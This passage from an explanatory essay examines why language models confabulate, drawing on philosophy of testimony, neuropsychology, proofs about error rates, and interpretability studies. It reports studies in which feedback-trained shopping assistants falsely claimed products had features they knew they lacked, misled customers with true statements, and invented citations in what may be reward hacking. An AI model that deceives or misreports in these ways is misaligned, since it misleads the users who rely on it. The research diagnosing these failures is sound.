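Here *αₛ* depends on the source, and *η* depends on the question and the suggested option. If they add up to 1, the model's chance of choosing the suggested option rises from 20% to about 40%, or from 50% to 73%. The professor had the most influence, while the friend and the dog had nearly the same effect. In its written reasoning, one model concluded, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

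Guo and colleagues also told two of the models that the source was a predictor that was never right. A hint from this predictor should rule out the option it names, but it made both models more likely to choose that option. The mere mention of the option doesn't explain this, because a hint that the answer was *not* a certain option made the models less likely to choose it. The models used the content of the testimony but didn't use the prompt's description of the speaker.

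Going along with a claim in the prompt differs from having learned it in training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false claims in the instructions to Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with a claim, it almost always named the prompt as the source of the claim. They also translated the model's middle-layer activations into words while it processed text that assumed the claim was true, and words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared well above their usual level. This did not happen in models trained on documents asserting the claim.

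The internal evidence is mixed. Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probes classified most false claims from the prompt as true. But when challenged, the prompted models abandoned these claims much more readily than models trained on them did, so a falsehood in the prompt seems to leave more room for doubt.

### Falsehoods that nobody stated

As far as anyone knows, nobody had ever stated the three titles before models invented them for Kalai's dissertation. Mácha thinks hallucinations usually involve claims that do not occur in the training data, but concedes this is hard to show. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues provide some evidence in *HALoGEN* (2025). They collected false statements from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 and searched large collections of training text for possible sources.

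| False output | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Python software packages that do not exist | 38–72% of the names appeared in the text, depending on the model |
| Meetings between historical figures whose lifetimes did not overlap | The two names rarely appeared in the same document |
| Wrong colleges for US senators | The right college was commonly in the text |
| Facts that the model OLMo added to summaries | No support in the documents sampled |

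The people who wrote the package names had often made no mistake, which weakens what looks like the best case for copied falsehoods. Some names belonged to a file within the writer's own project, and others to a function inside a larger package or to a package that has since become obsolete. The models took names that were correct in their original setting and used them where they were wrong. The percentages are also rough, because only OLMo's developers had published their training data. That data contained 28 of the 73 packages OLMo invented. For the other models, the researchers searched text that the developers might have used.

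The errors about senators suggest a failure of memory, because the training text contained the truth. The imaginary meetings are a mixed case. One prompt asked about the "famous meeting" between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. A model that described the meeting would have accepted a falsehood from the user but invented the details itself.

Accepting a falsehood can also lead a model to produce new ones. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to treat claims in the prompt as its own knowledge, and it sometimes made up authorities to support them. They also found that models trained on documents about a single false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones. False testimony may therefore encourage confabulation about subjects it did not cover.

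These results vary too much between subjects to show how common copying is in everyday use. Asking the same question several times gives some indication of whether a particular falsehood was copied, since the model should repeat a copied falsehood more consistently than an invented one. Correcting the training text could remove a copied myth, but an invented citation may not come from any false sentence in that text.

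## Is the answer itself false testimony?

Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* describes a lawyer who got into trouble in 2023 because a brief researched with ChatGPT cited cases that did not exist. ChatGPT had probably not taken those cases from any source, so it was not repeating someone else's false testimony. But the lawyer apparently trusted ChatGPT, so from the lawyer's side this looks like ordinary false testimony, in which a speaker states something false and a hearer takes the speaker's word for it.

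If a confabulated answer is false testimony, the fault may lie in what the model told the user, however it arrived at the answer. Philosophers have mostly debated whether a model can testify, but for diagnosing confabulation it matters more whether treating the answers as testimony helps to predict or correct them.

### What philosophers expect of a testifier

According to *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024), philosophers usually expect a testifier to intend to convey the information, to be responsible for its truth, and to be open to the kind of trust that can be betrayed. Machines seem to meet none of these conditions. Sanford Goldberg wrote in 2012 that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, not the computer. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated train announcements "fake testimony",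 but allows that a passenger who learns the voice is automated still has good reason to believe it.

Jennifer Lackey's definition, from *Learning from Words* (2008), seems broader. On her view, people testify if they reasonably intend their words to convey some information, or if others can reasonably take the words to convey it. ChatGPT's answers seem to meet the second condition. But Lackey also restricts testimony to persons, because persons have intentions, desires and motives that other sources of belief lack.

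Freiman proposes "AI-testimony" as a category separate from human testimony. An output qualifies if it states a proposition, if no other human is directly involved in producing or delivering it, and if it seems to the hearer much like human speech. The lawyer's fictitious cases would qualify. These conditions don't settle who is responsible for a false statement. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot, so either chatbots do not really speak or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

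### Can a chatbot assert anything?

People usually testify by asserting, which means presenting something as true. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion in *AI assertion*. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only been through pretraining fails the first requirement, since its outputs serve only to continue text plausibly. Fine-tuning a model for correctness may give its outputs the right function, but Butlin and Viebahn think that nobody can sanction such a model.

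Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that sanctioning, on this account, requires hearers to keep track of the speaker's credibility and the speaker to be sensitive to this. Losing credibility must also be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's record, and training on human ratings may make the chatbot sensitive to it. Butlin and Viebahn compare this to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after users press a button enough times to report wrong readings. The thermometer responds to criticism, but nothing bad happens to it, so it seems odd to say that anyone has sanctioned it. They see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so they take the same to be true of chatbots.

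Williams and Bayne prefer an intermediate category, "proto-asserters", for speakers that have some of the abilities that assertion requires, or have them only partly. They put both toddlers and chatbots in this category. When a toddler who has been to the zoo is asked about the day and answers "zoo!", it is unclear whether the toddler has asserted anything. Chatbots can defend a statement, explain it and withdraw it when challenged, though not perfectly.

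They also point out that nobody worries when a chatbot writes something false in a short story. Confabulation is a problem only when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact, so the concept already presupposes something like assertion. A functional diagnosis seems to need this part of the debate. It requires that models produce statements differently from stories and that people use them differently, but it doesn't require the model to have anything to lose.

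Another proposal is that a company asserts things through its chatbot, as a father might ask for flour by sending his daughter to the shop. Williams and Bayne object that no one plays the father's role in ordinary chatbot conversations. Nobody at OpenAI decided to tell the lawyer about those cases. The proposal works better when an organisation endorses all of its system's output, as a police department might with automated traffic fines.

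Some philosophers doubt that a chatbot's words mean anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, sets out three common reasons: chatbots may lack the causal or social connections that tie a word to its object, they have no intention to communicate, and they don't follow conventions the way speakers do. Mallory concludes that chatbots' words are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe. A user can treat generated text as a character's speech whatever produced it, just as an actor can use a banana as a dagger.

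Mallory still thinks that someone can learn the capital of Burkina Faso by asking Siri and getting the answer "Ouagadougou". *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* also accepts that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from words it considers meaningless. So whether a chatbot's words have meaning makes little difference to whether a user should believe them.

### Reading an answer like an instrument

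If a chatbot is not a speaker, its answers might be more like thermometer readings. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) discusses Ernest Sosa's account, on which a belief based on an instrument is justified only if the instrument is reliable and the user has good grounds for assuming so. Those grounds can be past success or other people's word. The comparison is imperfect because a thermometer does not produce sentences, and a user has to interpret its reading. For example, someone who sees a clock at 1:55:06 will probably conclude that the time is about 1:55, allowing for a small error.

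Iizuka argues that users treat a chatbot as a testifier when they take its answer at face value, and as an instrument when they interpret the same answer in light of how the chatbot works. For example, a lawyer who copies a chatbot's citation into a brief is treating the chatbot as a testifier. A lawyer who takes the citation as a hint that such cases may exist, and looks for them in a legal database, is treating it as an instrument.

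Even a user who only accepts or ignores statements can do better than the chatbot's overall accuracy by filtering them. In Iizuka's simple model, the chatbot is right with probability *a*, and the user correctly tells true statements from false ones with probability *b*. The chance that a statement the user accepts is true is then:

P(true | accepted) = ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

If the chatbot is right 60% of the time and the user judges its statements correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the statements the user accepts will be true. If the user judges no better than chance, the figure stays at 60%. Confabulation is likely to bring users' judgments closer to chance because an invented case name can look just like a real one. Iizuka says that nobody yet knows how well people filter what chatbots tell them, and that people may filter less well if they treat chatbots as human.

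Iizuka's account helps explain why the same false answer harms one user and not another. But because it classifies beliefs by what the recipient does, it can't explain why the chatbot produced the answer.

### Reliable statements and lucky ones

Lackey holds that a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker who lacks it, as long as the statement itself is reliable, so her view avoids the question of what goes on in the speaker. In a well-known example, a teacher privately rejects the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately, and the pupils can still learn it from the lessons. Lackey restricts her view to persons, but without that restriction, a chatbot that has no beliefs could be a source of knowledge in the same way.

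A statement can also be unreliable even when the speaker knows it is true. Suppose a guide tells visitors that a bridge opened in 1890. The guide knows this is right, but likes the sound of the date and would have given it no matter when the bridge opened. The visitors' belief is true only by luck.

This distinguishes language model answers that would otherwise look alike. If Einstein's dissertation had had another title, books and web pages would have given that title, and a model trained on them would probably have repeated it. But ChatGPT invented a wrong title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, and it might well have invented the same one if the real title had been different. Even if the invented title had happened to match the real one, a user could not have learned it from ChatGPT, for the same reason that the visitors can't learn the date from the guide.

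Whether a source counts as reliable also depends on which statements we group together. Suppose a model gives the right title for 95% of famous scientists and 5% of obscure ones. If nineteen out of twenty questions are about famous scientists, the model is right about 90% of the time overall, but it is still usually wrong when someone asks about an obscure one.

Lackey's condition describes well what is wrong with the answer from the user's point of view, but it may not be a separate diagnosis, since Bernecker's test for a genuine memory is nearly the same. The answer about Kalai is unreliable because the model never stored the title or could not recall it. The condition implies that the statement gives the user no knowledge, but we need the memory diagnosis to explain why.

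### The charge of bullshit

In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed a different fault, arguing that ChatGPT's falsehoods are bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or hallucinations. A liar misrepresents the facts or their own beliefs about them. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that a bullshitter may do neither. The bullshitter instead misrepresents the nature of the activity, by appearing to report facts without caring whether they are true.

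Hicks and colleagues argue in Scientific American that a chatbot produces text that sounds human and that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. They conclude that it bullshits even when it says something true. They also worry that treating chatbots as agents may shift blame away from the people who build and use them.

Pantsar and Fabry reject the term "bullshit" partly because they think bullshitting requires an agenda. Hicks and colleagues avoid this objection by distinguishing "hard" bullshit, which misleads the audience about the speaker's motives, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. Gunkel and Coghlan replied in 2025 that the definition should concern the output instead, and Jeremy Wyatt has built on their criticism with a more detailed account based on the quality of what a model writes. Defining bullshit by the output avoids having to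 decide whether a chatbot can care about anything, but the term then no longer explains how the output came about.

If all of a chatbot's output is bullshit, the term can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, which is a bigger problem for a diagnosis. ChatGPT uses the same process to answer questions about Einstein's dissertation and Kalai's. Hicks and colleagues also say there is little reason to think a chatbot's words connect to any internal representation. That seems too strong, since changing the Eiffel Tower's location as stored in GPT-J changed the model's travel advice.

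Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, makes the more limited claim that models can bullshit but need not, given suitable guardrails. On this account, a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Indifference to truth then varies between models, and researchers can try to measure it.

### Measuring indifference to truth

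Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a measure based on how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs. To estimate a belief, they ask the model a multiple-choice question about a statement and record the probability, *p*, that it gives to the answer "true". They then look at what the model claims in its ordinary reply, which they record as *y* = 1 if it presents the statement as true and *y* = 0 if it presents it as false. Their "Bullshit Index" is:

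BI = 1 − |r|, where r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(q(1 − q))

Here *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims, *μ₁* and *μ₀* are the average beliefs behind "true" and "false" claims, *σ* is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and *q* is the share of claims that are "true". The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 when claims hardly follow beliefs at all.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that each of five phones is waterproof, and 0.1 for each of five others. If it tells customers that only the first five are waterproof, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it also says that four of the others are waterproof, *r* falls to about 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. A model that consistently said the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because its claims would depend on its beliefs as much as an honest model's do, but its *r* would be −1.

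The index therefore separates two kinds of false answer. It stays low when a model reports something false that it believes, which Liang and colleagues call an honest mistake. It is high when the model makes claims without regard to what it believes, and only this second kind is an error of testimony.

Liang and colleagues tested this with a simulated shopping assistant. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had that feature. They compared small Llama models before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. A second model classified the assistant's replies. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8b. In the remaining replies, the assistant claimed that the product lacked the feature.

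| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | Claimed it, after training | Expressed uncertainty, before training | Expressed uncertainty, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly made the models less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confusing them about it. The results support this. When a product lacked the feature, the assistant had the correct information but claimed the opposite about two-thirds of the time. Neither missing knowledge nor a bad source can explain these false claims.

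The row where the assistant knew nothing about the feature is closer to confabulation. Before training, the assistant usually expressed uncertainty, as it should have. Afterwards, in more than four-fifths of cases, it claimed that the product had the feature. It lacked the same information both times, so the training changed only how it responded to not knowing.

These results also count against the view that every chatbot is indifferent to truth. The index can't exceed 1, so if it rose by 0.285, it must have started at 0.715 or lower. The models' claims followed their beliefs to some extent before the training weakened the connection.

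The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to current commercial models, because the experiment used small models from 2023 and 2024 and rewarded them for satisfying customers whom the truth would often disappoint. But it shows that this kind of training can lead a model to make false claims even when it still has the information that would have prevented them.

Using the index for the invented birthdays and thesis titles raises another problem. The index measures whether a model's claims depend on differences in its beliefs, so it works only when those beliefs differ. If a model gives every possible birthday about the same low probability, any date it names will fit its beliefs about equally well. The index is then little help in judging whether the answer was an honest mistake or bullshit.

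### When the fault is in the telling

If confabulation is a speaker's error, it should vary with the model's situation. Some evidence beyond the shopping test suggests that it does. Liang and colleagues told several assistants to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. Claims without evidence rose by about 26% for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking models to reason step by step first did not reliably make them more truthful, and it increased misleading statements and empty rhetoric. The researchers used an AI judge to identify these faults. The people they recruited to check it agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, though the judge matched the majority of them in 70–90% of cases.

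But a model can badly mislead a user without confabulating. In the shopping test, the most harmful habit after training was "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead, such as telling an investor that a fund has had strong returns while leaving out its high risks. Paltering was associated with a loss to the customer of 0.89 on the researchers' scale after training, up from 0.49 before, while the loss from unsupported claims barely changed (0.53, down from 0.58).

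A speaker can also be at fault without making more errors than anyone else. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but it writes "The answer is X" every time, so users have no warning about the other 15. If the model said it was not certain, it would still get 15 questions wrong, but users would know to check and the model would no longer be at fault as a speaker.

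DeVilling also reports asking a model in October 2024 for the time in Tokyo. The model answered 3:47 PM. When DeVilling pointed out that it had no access to the current time, the model apologised and admitted this. The model may simply have been agreeing with the objection, so its admission is weak evidence that it had known this all along and had spoken carelessly.

The speaker diagnosis explains why the lawyer's complaint was legitimate and why a model's wording matters. It also predicts that rewarding pleasing answers will produce more false ones. It does not predict that ChatGPT will get Kalai's dissertation wrong and Einstein's right, since ChatGPT would state both titles without qualification. More cautious wording would not help much on its own, because a model that hedged about every dissertation would give users no more reason to doubt Kalai's title than Einstein's.

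## Does the model fail to notice that it does not know?

To hedge about the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation but not Einstein's, a model would need some way to detect that it has learned only Einstein's. The rival to the perceptual, inferential and testimonial diagnoses is that confabulation is a failure to detect such gaps. A misreading, a bad inference or a bad source may produce a false answer, but the answer reaches the user only if nothing stops it.

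Neuropsychologists have long explained human confabulation similarly, as a gap in memory combined with a failure to check what comes to mind.

### Confabulation in patients

The word "confabulation" goes back to Korsakoff's descriptions of amnesic patients. Clinicians use it for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. Such patients feel strongly that they are right and resist correction, according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*.

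*Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, whose memory is impaired by frontal brain damage. Henry correctly reports that he is married with four children, but when asked how long he has been married, he says four months instead of 30 years. Asked how he could have four children after four months, he says that they are adopted, which is also false. His claim about the four months is a primary confabulation, and his claim about adoption, which defends it, is a secondary one. ChatGPT did something similar when it supported wrong answers with further false claims.

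Memory loss alone doesn't explain Henry's answers, since many people with severe amnesia say that they can't remember. Misremembering alone doesn't explain them either, since healthy people also have false memories. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* notes that some researchers consider these memories adaptive.

Several theorists have therefore added a second fault. The psychologist Morris Moscovitch, who called confabulation "honest lying", held that people remember by searching for a memory and then checking whether what comes back is plausible. In confabulating patients, the search and the check no longer work properly. The philosopher William Hirstein generalised the idea, proposing that the brain produces a false thought and then fails to examine and reject it. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex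 Damage* links the disorder to damage low in the front of the brain. Some of these patients act on their false memories, for example by taking a train to a job they held when they were young.

The evidence for a broad failure of self-control is mixed. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* reports that planning and similar abilities sometimes recover as confabulation stops. But patients who acted on their confabulations did no worse on tests of these abilities than equally amnesic patients who did not confabulate. The missing check is probably more specific, such as a filter that separates memories relevant to the present from those that are not.

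*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes another theory, in which many confabulations are real memories displaced in time. A model that names a former office-holder as the current one makes a similar mistake. An invented thesis title doesn't fit this theory, because it isn't a true memory of anything.

The source-monitoring framework of the psychologist Marcia Johnson and colleagues explains how a check could work without a record of where each memory came from. People infer the source from the memory's qualities. Vivid sights and sounds suggest that an event happened, while traces of mental effort suggest that they imagined it. People make this kind of judgment when they wonder whether they locked the door or only thought about locking it.

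Source monitoring in a language model is the ability to separate what the prompt contains, what the model learned in training and what it has just made up. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) lists weak source monitoring and too low a threshold for asserting something among the possible causes of hallucination. A model with weak source monitoring fails to notice that it does not know, while a model with too low a threshold notices but answers anyway, so the two problems need different remedies.

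### Where the comparison breaks down

*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that patients who confabulate still answer "I don't know" to some questions, such as what they did on 13 March 1985 or who was president of Mexico in 1975. Most healthy people would say the same. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, and the Bielik models almost never declined to answer questions about athletes who did not exist.

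This suggests two checks. One estimates, before any answer comes to mind, whether the person could be expected to answer the question. The other examines the answer that did come to mind. Confabulating patients seem to keep the first and lose the second. Language models are often closer to having only the second, since GPT-4 recognised most of its snowballing mistakes when asked about them separately. Chatbots also tend to concede when a user objects, whereas patients resist correction.

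An older theory held that patients confabulate to avoid the embarrassment of having no answer. Their willingness to say "I don't know" counts against this as a general explanation, although *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* accepts it for some passing confabulations in conversation. There is no reason to think a model feels embarrassed, but training can similarly lead it to make up an answer if giving none is scored as a failure.

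### Why pretraining produces falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues derive errors after pretraining from a comparison with an easier task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. A language model can take this test if we count it as accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Their result is:

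rate of writing errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudging statements) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of training text that the model would accept and the share of its own output that it would accept.

The proof considers the two ways of misjudging a statement:

- If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. The share of errors it accepts is therefore no greater than its chance of writing one of them.
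- If the model rejects true statements that make up, say, 10% of the training text, calibration requires it to write statements that it would reject about 10% of the time. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest must be errors.

Adding the two cases gives the bound. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the test.

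A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If a model misjudges 10% of the test statements and δ is 0.01, at least 18% of its answers must be errors (0.20 − 0.005 − 0.01). The bound is not useful for true-or-false questions, which have as many valid answers as false ones, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

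They expect δ to be small after pretraining. If it were large, the model could predict its training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

A second result gives the floor for arbitrary facts. It covers questions whose right answers are random and unrelated to one another, with only one way of writing each answer. With probability of at least 99%:

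rate of writing errors ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. If *s* is 20%, *m* is 364 and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18% with 100 million examples but only 7.7% with one million. The familiar statement that the error rate is at least *s* is therefore an approximation for large amounts of data. The approximation is close, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is little more than *s*.

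The floor comes from facts missing from the training sample, so it applies even to a model that gets every once-seen fact right. The argument uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of the birthdays mentioned in a large sample belong to people mentioned only once, about a fifth of further mentions will concern people missing from the sample. A calibrated model that memorised every birthday it saw would still have to write about the missing people, and would nearly always get their birthdays wrong.

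In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala had already proved a simpler version that left out prompts and "I don't know" responses. Neither version depends on a model's architecture.

Neither shows that confabulation is unavoidable. A program that answers questions from a list and says "I don't know" to everything else never errs. It avoids the bound because it is badly calibrated to ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues think post-training could in principle reduce errors to zero.

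The difference between judging whether a statement is valid and judging whether one knows is important for the monitoring diagnosis. If a model never saw a person's birthday, no check could identify the right date, but a check could detect that no date is much more likely than the others. Pretraining does little to teach a model to act on this, because people who write "was born on" usually go on to give a date.

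### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors survive post-training partly because of how tests are scored. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a wrong guess scores no worse than admitting ignorance.

They propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question, to award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. A model with a chance *p* of being right can then expect to score:

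p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

A guess's average score is positive only if its chance of being right, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper lists the penalty as 2, which appears to be a mistake.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, compared with 0.6 under right-or-wrong scoring.

| Threshold | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
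|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Some school exams have worked this way. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 20%, the chance of guessing correctly among five options.

The incentive to guess is weaker for some questions than others. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a random guess always beats a blank in multiple choice, but that in open-ended questions the model needs some information about the answer to gain from guessing. A blind guess gains 0.25 points on average with four options, about 0.003 on a birthday and almost nothing on a thesis title. So scoring can't directly explain why a model invents a thesis title when it knows nothing about the real one. To explain this indirectly, scoring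 would have to teach a general habit of answering that carries over to questions where guessing gains almost nothing.

### Objections to the scoring argument

*Paper close reading*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, examines why the leading models hallucinate less than they used to while their scores on these tests keep rising. When the post's author repeated the birthday question, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 declined to answer, but DeepSeek's default model still gave three wrong dates. Letting it reason at length did not help, but it said it didn't know when told explicitly that it could.

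DeepSeek's change of answer suggests that it had some signal that it did not know, but a low threshold for answering, though a single question is weak evidence. The improvement in other models is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' argument if developers also train against false answers. Kalai and colleagues say only that hallucinations persist "partly" because of how tests score models.

The same post raises the problem of graders who can't recognise a falsehood. Such graders would undermine the proposed penalties too. If the grader accepts half of all wrong answers, the guess with a 60% chance of being right scores an average of 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 at a threshold of 0.75, so guessing again scores better than abstaining.

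Models might answer wrongly because they lack the fact, because training rewards answers, or both. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate these causes with 900 questions about publications and court cases that were well known, obscure but real, or nonexistent. Across twelve versions of open models at different stages of training, post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in the three original base models.

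These results fit the incentive account, but Naboulsi had also expected the rise to be concentrated where the incentive to invent a citation was strongest, and it was not. Training to follow instructions could also explain the figures, since it tends to make a model supply sources when a user asks for them. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the question.

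Commercial pressure may also encourage guessing. Wei Xing argues in ScienceAlert that users want confident answers and that estimating uncertainty takes extra computing power, so companies have reasons to tolerate guessing regardless of what the tests reward.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, must always produce a next token and has no internal mechanism for withholding an answer. On their view, a low probability shows only that the training text contains few precedents, not that the model recognises its ignorance.

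But "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, so having to write something doesn't force a model to guess. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce this phrase as a pattern of text, but that helps only if the model produces it when it lacks the answer. For an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, a lack of precedent in the training text is a good sign that the model doesn't know it. Their preferred remedy is an external program that checks each claim against a database and blocks the ones it can't confirm. This works because the database contains the facts, so it is little evidence of what a model can detect alone.

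### The decision to answer or abstain

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Vy Nguyen and colleagues looked for this decision inside ten models from five families, ranging from 3 to 14 billion weights. They drew questions from three sets, each mixing answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as a question about a passage that doesn't contain the answer.

The researchers compared the scores that a model gives to possible first tokens of its reply. They collected tokens that open phrases such as "I don't know" or "insufficient evidence", and treated all the others as the start of an answer. They then defined a margin:

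Δ = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token)

A margin of zero or more favours answering. On one unanswerable question, the margin for Qwen 3.5 4B was +3.25, so the best answering token was about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

The models seem to have some sense of which questions they can answer, because the margin tended to be higher for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with AUROC, here the chance that an answerable question has a higher margin than an unanswerable one. It averaged 0.811 and ranged from 0.640 to 0.913 across models and question sets. But the margin favoured answering on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

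To find the parts responsible, the researchers put an adjustable gate on every attention head and every MLP sublayer (the other main type of component, which transforms the activations at each position separately). Each gate could pass, reduce or block the component's output. With the model's weights frozen, they trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, once with added pressure to open all the gates and once with added pressure to close them. Most gates opened or closed accordingly. They labelled components commitment-promoting if their gates stayed open despite pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if their gates stayed closed despite pressure to open.

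In the median model, 5.2% of the components resisted the pressure to answer, and these make up the circuit. The components that promote committing to an answer tend to come earlier. The push towards answering grew through the first 80% of a model's layers, whether or not the model eventually declined. It then reversed sharply when the model correctly abstained, but kept growing for a while when the model wrongly answered. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal to abstain exists but is often too late and too weak.

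The next table shows what happened when they amplified each kind of component up to threefold.

| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplifying the commitment-promoting components tenfold nearly eliminated wrongful refusals, but amplifying the abstention-promoting components even a thousandfold did not eliminate wrongful answers. This supports the claim that the abstention-promoting components are comparatively weak.

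The first row shows that models declined about a third of the questions they could have answered, so eagerness to answer does not fully explain their errors. Their signal of whether they know an answer errs in both directions, and moving the threshold for answering reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

The labels are also less clear than they sound. Removing the abstention-promoting components made the models answer more, as expected, but so did removing the commitment-promoting ones. Removing the latter switched 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also lowered the average AUROC by 0.17, so these components apparently carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question, in addition to pushing the model to answer.

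The models contain more of that information than the margin captures. A small network that read the contributions of the circuit's components separately was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin at deciding whether to answer, and it cut wrongful refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%. This is good evidence for a monitoring failure, since the models had information that would have improved their decisions.

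Results on unanswerable questions are less direct evidence about confabulation, because a model can also lack the answer to a question that has one. Kalai's birthday is a definite date, for example, but nothing in the question's wording shows that the model hasn't stored it. The features for familiar names in Gemma and Claude are more relevant to questions like this.

### Can a model inspect its own states?

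If monitoring requires some access to internal states, it matters whether language models have any. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by adding a representation of a concept to a model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought". To obtain the representation for each of 50 words, the researchers recorded the activations produced by a request to talk about the word, then subtracted the average for other words.

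At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the addition and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It made no false detections in 100 trials without an addition. In the successful trials, it reported an added thought before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the addition from its own words.

Another experiment tested whether models confuse such a thought with text they have read. The researchers showed a model a sentence while adding an unrelated concept, such as bread, to the activations for that sentence. They asked it either to say what word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. Every model did both tasks well above chance, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. But removing the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models much worse.

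In the experiment closest to human source monitoring, researchers forced the word "bread" into Claude's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. If the researchers had added the concept of bread to its activations before the forced word, Claude often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the concept after the word did not have a similar effect, so Claude seems to have relied on its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own.

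In Henry's story about adopting his children, an invented reason also supports a false starting point. But Claude's check was working and used the right evidence, which the researchers had falsified.

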